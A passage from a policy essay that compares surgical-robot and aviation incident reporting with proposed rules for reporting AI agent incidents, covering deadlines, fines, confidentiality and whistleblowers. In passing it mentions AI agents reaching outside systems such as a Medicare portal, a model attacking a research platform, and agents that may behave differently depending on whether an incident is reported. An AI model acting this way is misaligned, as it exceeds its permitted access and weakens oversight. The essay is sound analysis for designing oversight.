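Shareholders then sued. Cohen Milstein's *Intuitive Surgical Inc. Derivative Litigation*, written by a law firm that represented the plaintiffs, describes a settlement in which directors and officers paid $15 million in cash and options back to the company, which also had to adopt new product safety measures. Another group of shareholders settled for $42.5 million in 2018. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* states that Intuitive denied any wrongdoing and that the court did not decide in favor of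 either side.

The settlements cost far more than any fine the FDA could easily have imposed. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act caps the agency's own fines for device violations at $15,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, before adjustment for inflation. But shareholders sue over what a company told investors, and they have no reason to act if a late report leaves the share price unchanged. A developer without publicly traded shares also faces less of this pressure.

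Companies and individuals that fail to report adverse events can face civil and criminal penalties, so Makary's 2013 remark, reported by HealthLeaders, that the duty to report "has no teeth" goes slightly too far. The law firm Cooley's *DOJ Targets Failure to Report Adverse Events* (2026) discusses a Justice Department action this year against the device company ExThera. Everhart and colleagues think the FDA should use these powers more, starting with warning letters and following up with companies that ignore them. Intuitive's history supports following up. Two earlier warnings to the company apparently achieved little because nothing happened when it failed to act on them.

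### What aviation does for pilots who report

Penalties work poorly when only the person who made a mistake knows about it. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, and all 92 people on board died. The crew and the controller had misunderstood each other about when the aircraft could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident there. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to TWA.

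The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in response. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send it a confidential account of anything that seemed unsafe. NASA has run the system since 1976 instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), because pilots did not trust the FAA, which could take away their licences. NASA staff may call the reporter to ask for details. They then remove the names, send the identifying part of the form back to the reporter and publish many of the accounts in a searchable database.

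Under FAA policy, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days will normally avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

ASRS has received well over a million reports, many of them about near misses that no instrument would have recorded. Like MAUDE's, these reports can't show how often something happens, and NASA warns users of this. The offer of immunity probably also affects what people report, because it gives pilots a personal reason to report their own mistakes, such as flying at the wrong altitude, but not hazards such as a poorly designed switch.

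Voluntary reporting works less well where people have no such incentive. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals and found that about 45 percent had encountered an adverse event with a medical device, but only 17 percent had ever reported one. Results varied widely between surveys, and some respondents may have had a legal duty to report.

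The EU's aviation rule, Regulation 376/2014, requires certain people to report safety events and protects those who do. Pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance staff and certain others must report listed types of events within 72 hours, and their organisation then has 72 hours to inform the national authority. If there is a possible safety risk, the organisation must send preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days and should normally send the final results within three months. People can report any other hazard voluntarily.

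In exchange, national databases must not record the reporter's name. Employers must not punish staff for what they report, and governments generally must not prosecute unintentional violations they know of only through a report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. Aviation specialists call this arrangement a just culture.

Evidence that such protection increases reporting comes from Denmark, which introduced a similar system in 2001. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international group of aviation safety specialists, reports from Danish air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The new law made reporting both compulsory and safe for the reporter, so the figures can't show which change mattered more. The increase doesn't prove that flying became safer, but its size suggests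 that controllers had been leaving many incidents unreported.

Device law also offers limited protection. A hospital's report is generally not admissible in a private lawsuit unless the reporter knew it was false. Manufacturers do not have this protection, and it would not reassure a nurse whose main fear is how the head surgeon will react.

### Collecting outcomes without waiting for reports

Makary's preferred remedy was a registry, a database that records the outcomes of all operations or a large share of them. He told HealthLeaders that surgeons already had one for chest operations, and that one for robotic surgery could have shown within the first few years which operations benefited from the robot. Makary became head of the FDA in 2025.

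Hip implants are good evidence that registries are useful. In 2010 DePuy recalled its ASR hips after data from the National Joint Registry of England and Wales showed that 12 to 13 percent of patients had needed another operation within five years. Surgeons would not necessarily have reported each repeat operation as an adverse event, because any hip implant can fail. The high rate became visible only because the registry also counted the patients whose hips were fine.

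But a registry contains only what its designers decided to record. A hip registry can count second operations, but a surgical registry would probably miss a robot that froze for two minutes without harming the patient. Registries are also slow, since measuring a five-year failure rate takes five years.

Everhart and colleagues suggest a cheaper form of active surveillance, which adds each device's unique identifier to insurance claims and electronic health records. Existing billing codes are not enough because they miss many robotic procedures. Noam Tau and Daniel Shepshelovich, who analyzed FDA safety notices, also argue that waiting for direct reports may delay detection, as Schneider (2020) describes in *Study calls for proactive surveillance of device AEs*.

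Active surveillance still needs enforcement if companies run it. The FDA often approves a product on condition that the manufacturer continues to study it. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) found that many of these studies are behind schedule or overdue.

### First notices for AI agents

An AI agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times in a month, so a 30-day deadline would be too long for severe incidents. For example, OpenAI emailed Services Australia about the Medicare portal breach at least 29 days after documenting it, which might still have met the device rule's deadline.

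The EU aviation rule is a better model. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would send a short notice within 72 hours, a preliminary analysis within 30 days and a final report within three months. In the first notice, the developer should state what happened, which systems the agent reached, which model version was running and whether the logs have been preserved, without yet committing to a cause. The EU's AI Act already lets providers of high-risk systems file an incomplete report first. The short reports that the US states require could also serve as first notices if the laws required a follow-up.

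Early notices will sometimes be wrong. If a regulator punishes honest mistakes in them, lawyers will soon be writing the notices and disclosing as little as possible. The regulator should accept corrections without penalty for a fixed period, perhaps until the preliminary analysis is due.

Deciding when to start the clock is harder. The device rule starts it when any employee has the relevant information, but an automated monitor may be the first to detect an incident involving an AI agent. If the clock starts only once a person knows, a developer can postpone its deadline by leaving alerts unread. Starting it at every alert would avoid this, but false alarms will then start it thousands of times a day. One solution would be to give developers a separate deadline for reviewing alerts, such as three days for suspected access to an outside system and a month for minor alerts. The reporting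 clock would start when the reviewer confirmed the event or when the time for review ran out, whichever came first.

OpenAI's cases suggest that this would matter more than the choice between 72 hours and 15 days. The company often took months to notice an incident, so a shorter deadline after discovery would have made little difference. BD's 2 million service records similarly show that a company can hold evidence for years without anyone looking at it.

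### Fines and the size of the developer

California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for failing to report a critical safety incident. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue is more than $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, it would be 0.002 percent.

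The EU can impose much larger fines. Under the AI Act, the Commission may fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same company with $50 billion in turnover, the limit would be $1.5 billion.

A fine deters less when regulators are unlikely to discover the missing report. Suppose a developer expects them to discover one in 20 unreported incidents. A $1 million fine then costs it an average of $50,000 per unreported incident, which may be less than the cost of investigating and reporting one properly. The state could raise the fine to $20 million or check samples of activity logs to discover more unreported incidents. Checking logs also catches incidents the developer missed by accident.

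Very large fines can discourage reporting. They give a developer a reason to argue that an event doesn't meet the definition, and under the state laws that argument is often easy to make. They may also deter staff from investigating a suspicious run, because they could find something reportable. A sensible penalty scheme would reserve the largest fines for concealment and for ignoring alerts, and impose little or nothing on a developer that promptly reports its own mistake. The injured party should still be able to claim compensation, since a prompt report doesn't make up for the loss.

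### Published or confidential

California's law exempts incident reports from public records requests. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will instead publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. One sensible reason for keeping the reports confidential is that they may describe weaknesses that other agents still have. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that attackers could target the reporting system itself, and a database of unrepaired faults in the most capable AI models would be valuable to a criminal or a hostile government.

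But the FDA's experience shows that secrecy has drawbacks. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* found that manufacturers had reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions through the old summary programme in 2017 alone. Doctors could request the details under freedom of information law, but an answer could take up to two years. The programme may have made the FDA's reviews more efficient, as the agency said, but it kept surgeons from using the reports when choosing a stapler.

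Aviation keeps the reporter's identity confidential and publishes the event. This would be difficult with AI developers because there are so few of them. If California's summary mentioned one incident in which a model attacked a research platform, most people in the industry could name the company. A better compromise would be to immediately tell anyone whose systems the agent entered, keep the technical details confidential until the developer has repaired the fault, and then publish an edited report under the company's name. Limiting the confidential period to perhaps 90 days would stop developers from keeping a report secret by never finishing the repair.

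Publishing incident reports can also make candid developers look worse, as Anthropic's 21 entries in METR's collection show. Publishing a list of late reporters, as Everhart and colleagues suggest, would help. A regulator could rank developers by how quickly they report incidents instead of how many they report. A company that promptly reported 50 incidents would then look better than one with five incidents that outsiders had to uncover.

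### Employees who speak up

Some incidents will come to light only if an employee tells someone. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

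The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with the outside evaluator METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

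The public evidence isn't enough to decide who is right. A company may have good reasons to dismiss someone who shares confidential information carelessly, and an outside evaluator does not need to know everything. But OpenAI may have applied its rules more strictly to people whose views were inconvenient. To decide, an independent body would have to read the messages and compare them with what other staff had sent to METR without being punished.

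The effect on colleagues doesn't depend entirely on the answer. An engineer who finds a worrying log next month will know that three people lost their jobs after a dispute about sharing information, and may decide to say nothing. Danish controllers seem to have reasoned similarly before 2001. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell outside evaluators. Such rules would also make real breaches easier to prove.

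California's whistleblower protection would probably not have helped much. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but only if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. It does not cover reports to an outside evaluator. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. A researcher reporting the Medicare breach might not have met that test, for the same reason that OpenAI had no duty to report it.

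The law requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel and to keep employees who use it informed about what is done with their reports. This is useful if managers are willing to listen. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act and lets employees report directly to the authorities, but it protects public disclosures only under certain conditions.

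AI laws could use the same list of event types to decide what developers must report and which employee reports are protected. An employee who reports a listed type of event to the regulator in good faith should be protected even if the event turns out not to be serious. The laws could also let employees report to approved outside evaluators, who would have to keep trade secrets confidential.

### Mandatory, voluntary or both

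The case for mandatory reporting is strongest for severe incidents, because companies have little to gain from disclosing them and a voluntary system puts honest companies at a disadvantage. Although many reports in Everhart and colleagues' study were late, 71 percent of the more than four million arrived within 30 days, and companies would be unlikely to volunteer that many.

Supporters of voluntary reporting can reply that a company required to report will describe as little as it can, and the device narratives are often vague. People who choose to report are likely to explain more, and they aren't limited to a definition that legislators wrote before anyone had seen the problem. Most of OpenAI's published cases fall outside the state laws, so legal duties alone would have produced very few of them. But OpenAI wrote its disclosure framework only after outsiders had exposed the wiki case,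 and a company can abandon a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive.

The two approaches also suit different reporters. ASRS works because a pilot has information nobody else has and fears losing a licence. An engineer at an AI developer is much more like the pilot than the company is. The company has lawyers, investors and a product to sell, and giving it confidentiality and immunity for everything it reports would mostly protect its reputation.

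A combined system could therefore require developers to report a defined list of serious events under their own name, and let individuals report near misses and doubts in confidence. The EU aviation rule shows that one law can both require reports and strongly protect the people who make them. Critics might object that AI companies have no professional tradition like that of pilots, whose own lives depend on learning from other crews' mistakes. An engineer at an AI company risks much less if an agent breaks into someone else's server, so the protection may bring in fewer reports than it did in Denmark.

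If confidential reports went to the office that fines developers, employees might worry that a small admission would start a large investigation, and developers might try to find out who had filed the report. Having a separate body receive the reports, as NASA does for the FAA, costs more and delays enforcement when a report describes something dangerous. That body would need a narrow exception for imminent harm and would have to explain it before anyone filed.

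## Where surgical robots and AI agents differ

Surgeons and pilots are usually present when the failures they report happen. An AI agent may be working with nobody watching, its developer may replace the underlying model within a month, and an attacker may have caused the failure. Lessons from surgical robots that rely on users to notice a failure are therefore less useful for agents, while recording exact versions and checking reports against independent data become more important. A developer that investigates its own agent has much the same conflict of interest as Intuitive has when it investigates its own robots.

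### When nobody is watching

A surgical team notices when the robot fails, sometimes before the operation begins, and often keeps the failure from hurting anyone. An AI agent that pays invoices overnight has no one watching it, so if it misreads an account number, the money may be gone before an employee arrives in the morning.

This weakens the lesson that a product's users should report its failures, because deployers can report only what they notice. Requiring deployers to report would still be worthwhile, but regulators would have to rely more on active surveillance, such as sampling activity logs.

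The case for reporting malfunctions is stronger when an AI agent runs unwatched. A surgical robot's manufacturer may judge that a repeat malfunction is unlikely to cause serious harm partly because a trained team is in the room. Without that team, the same kind of error is more likely to cause harm. Near misses are also harder to detect. In surgery, the person who prevented the harm can usually describe what happened. An unwatched agent's error may be harmless only because a bank's system happened to be down, and nobody would know unless they read the log.

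Having a person supervise an agent gives only limited protection against its errors. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, a set of slides by an FDA official (Agler, 2026), lists the risks of giving devices more autonomy. The machine may carry out an error before the user can override it. Clinicians may defer to it even when it is wrong, or lose track of the patient's condition because they have less to do. An employee who supervises a payment agent could make the same mistakes. The developer could then blame the employee who clicked "approve", just as a device manufacturer can blame the surgeon.

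### Harm that no victim would report

A surgical injury happens to one patient, whom the hospital can identify and examine. An agent can harm many users by amounts so small that nobody complains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent misreads a type of discount and overpays one invoice in ten by €2. A firm with 1,000 invoices a month loses €200, which its bookkeeper may never notice. If 3,000 such firms use the same agent, together they lose €600,000 a month.

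Rules that judge each event by its severity work badly when one fault causes small losses at many firms, because no single firm has a serious incident. California's clause on catastrophic harm refers to a single incident, and thousands of small overpayments might not count as one, even if the total were enormous. It would make more sense to add up the harm from one fault across all customers, which only the developer can do.

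Harm can be delayed with both surgical robots and AI agents. Most of the deaths that Alemzadeh and colleagues read about occurred after the operation. But a surgical patient who gets worse will normally go back to a doctor, who can ask about the operation. Someone who is refused a loan because an agent summarised their application wrongly may never learn that an agent was involved. Passive surveillance is therefore likely to miss even more harm from agents than from robots.

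### Products that change within days

A da Vinci model stays in use for years, with occasional changes to its software and instruments, whereas an agent's developer can change the AI model, the instructions or the tools within days.

Slow trend analysis is much less useful for AI agents because their versions are replaced so quickly. Intuitive recalled its stapler cartridges after five reports in about two years. At that pace, an agent version in use for three months would produce 0.6 reports on average, and the developer would probably replace it before anyone saw a pattern. Popular agents do far more work than staplers and should generate reports faster, but the regulator would have to read them within weeks. A 14-year study like the one on robots would mostly describe agents that no longer exist.

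Fast changes also make repairs easier. Intuitive had to ask hospitals to return the cartridges, while a developer can often correct every customer's agent with one update. But the developer may do this without telling anyone. A duty to report corrections, like the one Intuitive broke, would matter even more for agents, because an unannounced change to an agent's instructions may be the only sign that the developer has found a hazard. Customers need to know about the change so they can check what the old version did to their accounts.

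Because one model runs in many products, a fault can also reach thousands of firms on the same day. This strengthens the case for reading reports from different products together, but it complicates the rule that the manufacturer should file. People seldom doubt which company makes a da Vinci, but an agent may combine models and tools from several companies. If a failure came from the way these interacted, each company could truthfully say that its own product had worked. The law would still have to make one of them responsible for the report, probably the one that assembled the agent.

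### Attackers who know the rules

Alemzadeh and colleagues had no category for sabotage when they sorted robot malfunctions, and they probably didn't need one. For agents, Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish safety reporting, which aims to protect other people from the AI system, from security reporting, which aims to protect the system from attackers. A security report also needs information about the attacker, and the surgical evidence offers little help with that.

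An attacker can also study the reporting rules. If developers only had to report wrong payments above €10,000, a thief could take €9,900 at a time. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers may design attacks that don't show up in incident reports, and that agents may behave differently depending on whether someone files a report.

Even published totals can reveal that a confidential report exists if an attacker files false ones. Suppose a regulator publishes the number of incidents in a category only once it has at least five reports. A company that suspects a competitor of having had such an incident could file four false reports. If the category then appears in the statistics, somebody else must have filed a report.

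The FDA accepts device reports from anyone, which would be riskier for an AI regulator unless it checked who was reporting. The threat of attack also weakens the case for publishing narratives quickly and strengthens the case for comparing reports with records that neither the agent nor the attacker can change. But the whole system should not be designed around attackers. Pustozerova and colleagues note that researchers have written a great deal about attacks on AI but documented relatively few in actual use. Attackers have mostly preferred cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords.

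### Evidence that is already digital

Incidents are easier to document for AI agents than for surgical robots. Almost everything an agent does passes through software that can record it as it happens, whereas a surgical team has to reconstruct events from memory, and the hospital may have thrown the instrument away. Software could also fill in the task, model version, tools and times on the incident report. Of the faults in the device reporting system, incomplete reports are therefore the easiest to avoid for agents, provided that someone keeps the logs.

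Keeping an agent's logs properly takes planning. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the information an agent is working from may exist only briefly, so the developer or deployer has to decide in advance to save it. If parts of the agent run on different machines, their clocks may disagree, which makes it hard to establish the order of events. Pustozerova and colleagues say that storing so much material efficiently while protecting it from tampering is an unsolved research problem. Even a perfect log would not show how a missing payment affected the supplier who was owed it.

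### Surgical robots are becoming more like agents

Some surgical systems already act without a command for each movement. Agler's examples include Moon Surgical's Maestro, which recognises an instrument in the camera image and moves the camera to keep the instrument centred. *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), a blog post by the insurer Medmarc, reports that the US research agency ARPA-H will provide up to $175.3 million over five years for more ambitious autonomous surgical robots, including some that treat strokes from inside the blood vessels.

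In telesurgery, the surgeon is not in the room either, and is often hundreds of miles from the patient, as Kelly (2026) explains in *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?*. If the robot fails, the surgeon and the staff beside the patient may each see only part of what happened, and an investigator would also need records of the connection between the two sites. Similarly, when an AI agent fails, the deployer and the developer may each hold only part of the evidence.

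The FDA is dealing with autonomous and remotely operated surgical robots separately from ordinary ones. In September 2026 it issued a 50-page draft guidance on robotically assisted surgical devices, apparently the first formal guidance on them from its device centre. According to Medmarc, the draft covers robots that a qualified practitioner directly controls or supervises. It excludes autonomous robots and those with a console outside the operating room, although the FDA considers some of the recommendations relevant to them.

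The FDA's draft guidance sets out what manufacturers should submit before they sell a surgical robot. Kelly's *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (2026) lists topics such as delays between command and movement, control of the instruments, software, cybersecurity, clinical data and training. It does not list logging or monitoring after sale, which is unsurprising because the draft covers premarket submissions. The comments on the draft also seem to concentrate on the period before sale. Industry and patient groups asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements, align the draft with its other guidance, and address questions about animal testing and simulation, according to *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

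The FDA held a public workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robots on December 2 and 3, 2026. Its goal, according to the agency's notice, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), was to learn from users' experience and exchange ideas on how to evaluate benefits and risks. The FDA has already authorised more than 50 robotic systems, as RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports. But even the present reporting form would need some thought, because it includes a question about who was operating the device, and an autonomous robot may have no operator.

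The FDA invited comments until October 19 on a discussion paper about medical devices with generative AI. The paper describes several ways to monitor devices after sale in proportion to their risk, and it considers AI agents (FDA, 2026). It is neither draft nor final guidance (The ASCO Post, 2026), so it creates no duty to keep logs. Firmer rules may follow, since guidance on AI and surgical robots is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026).

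The discussion paper's most useful idea for AI agents is to judge risk by both how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports this approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but wants the FDA to refine it. Today's surgical robots act with little independence, though their errors can have serious consequences, so their reporting system could depend heavily on surgeons. A payment agent that moves large sums without approval acts independently and can also cause serious harm, so it would need closer monitoring than one that only drafts payments.

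Surgeons and manufacturers are also considering better monitoring. A meeting agenda from the Society of Robotic Surgery, *Regulatory Session* (2026), listed AI monitoring and digital feedback loops after sale as discussion topics, but it doesn't show that anyone has adopted them.

### Whether a report can show what the software did

Reports on medical devices with AI give an early idea of how well a reporting system built for hardware works for software. TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, announced that it had added machine learning. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by Tuoi Tre News, compared the reports from before and after the change. In TruDi's roughly three years without AI, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions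 and one injury. In the about four years since, it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured.

Reports about TruDi rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. We can't tell whether it became more dangerous without knowing how many operations used it. If its use had grown about ninefold, the report rate per operation would be unchanged.

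Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. Two patients who had strokes blame the AI in lawsuits, and Acclarent denies the claim. Acclarent's owner, Integra LifeSciences, says the reports show only that a TruDi was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury. Integra is right that the reports can prove little, because a surgeon who sees a wrong position on the screen cannot tell whether the machine-learning software or another part of the system produced it. To find out, someone would have to replay the data from that operation with and without the AI, which is possible only if the system stored the data.

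The same investigation found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 on products in the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices. At least 115, or 8 percent, mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. Users often cannot see software fail, so it may have contributed to more of these events. But the devices also run plenty of ordinary software, so AI may have contributed to fewer than 115.

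Some reports do point to the algorithm. One alleged that Sonio Detect, a program for prenatal ultrasound, put the wrong labels on parts of the fetus. The user could see the picture and the label together, so the mistake was obvious. It was much harder to judge 16 reports that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic concluded that its device had missed only one event, and attributed some of the others to problems displaying the data. That may be correct, but outsiders can't check it because Medtronic declined to explain each case fully.

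Users of AI agents will probably face the same problem. They can report an obviously wrong answer on their screen, but only someone with the logs can tell whether a missing payment was due to the model, a tool or the display.

Reports after sale are especially important for AI-enabled devices because the FDA does not require most of their manufacturers to test them on patients first. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 such devices to 182 recalls, 43 percent of which came less than a year after authorisation. But the FDA also needs staff who can understand the reports. According to Tuoi Tre News, about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025. An AI regulator would also need enough engineers to understand the reports it receives, however well its forms are designed.

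### Why learn from such a faulty system?

The faults in adverse event reporting for surgical robots are a serious objection to using it as a starting point for AI agents. The system may miss five malfunctions in six, nearly all its robot reports come from manufacturers, and Intuitive was able to file about 1,400 alleged injuries as a single report. Measuring a fault also does not guarantee that anyone will fix it. Congress's auditors were examining hospitals' reporting in the 1990s, and two decades later FDA inspectors still found hospitals that had not reported deaths.

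But designers can learn from device reporting without copying it. Researchers have measured its faults using more than two decades of reports, and their findings can help designers decide where to focus. For example, reporters left out the type of surgery far more often when nobody was hurt. An AI regulator should therefore expect the biggest gaps in reports on minor incidents, where automatic entries would help most. Three companies accounted for 55 percent of late device reports, which suggests pursuing a few persistent offenders may achieve more than shortening the deadline for everyone.

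A new system would have faults too, and at first nobody would know what they were. Researchers have barely tested the reporting schemes they proposed for AI agents, and California's law has been in force for less than a year. Aviation is better at getting people to report their own mistakes, but it relies on crews who were present and could lose their licences, so its approach suits unwatched agents no better than surgery's does.

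Researchers could measure the faults of device reporting only because the FDA publishes so much of the data. Alemzadeh and colleagues counted the missing fields in reports they downloaded, and Everhart and colleagues used the dates in the reports to find late ones. California plans to publish only an annual summary of AI incidents, so outside researchers would not be able to see which fields developers leave blank or how late they report.
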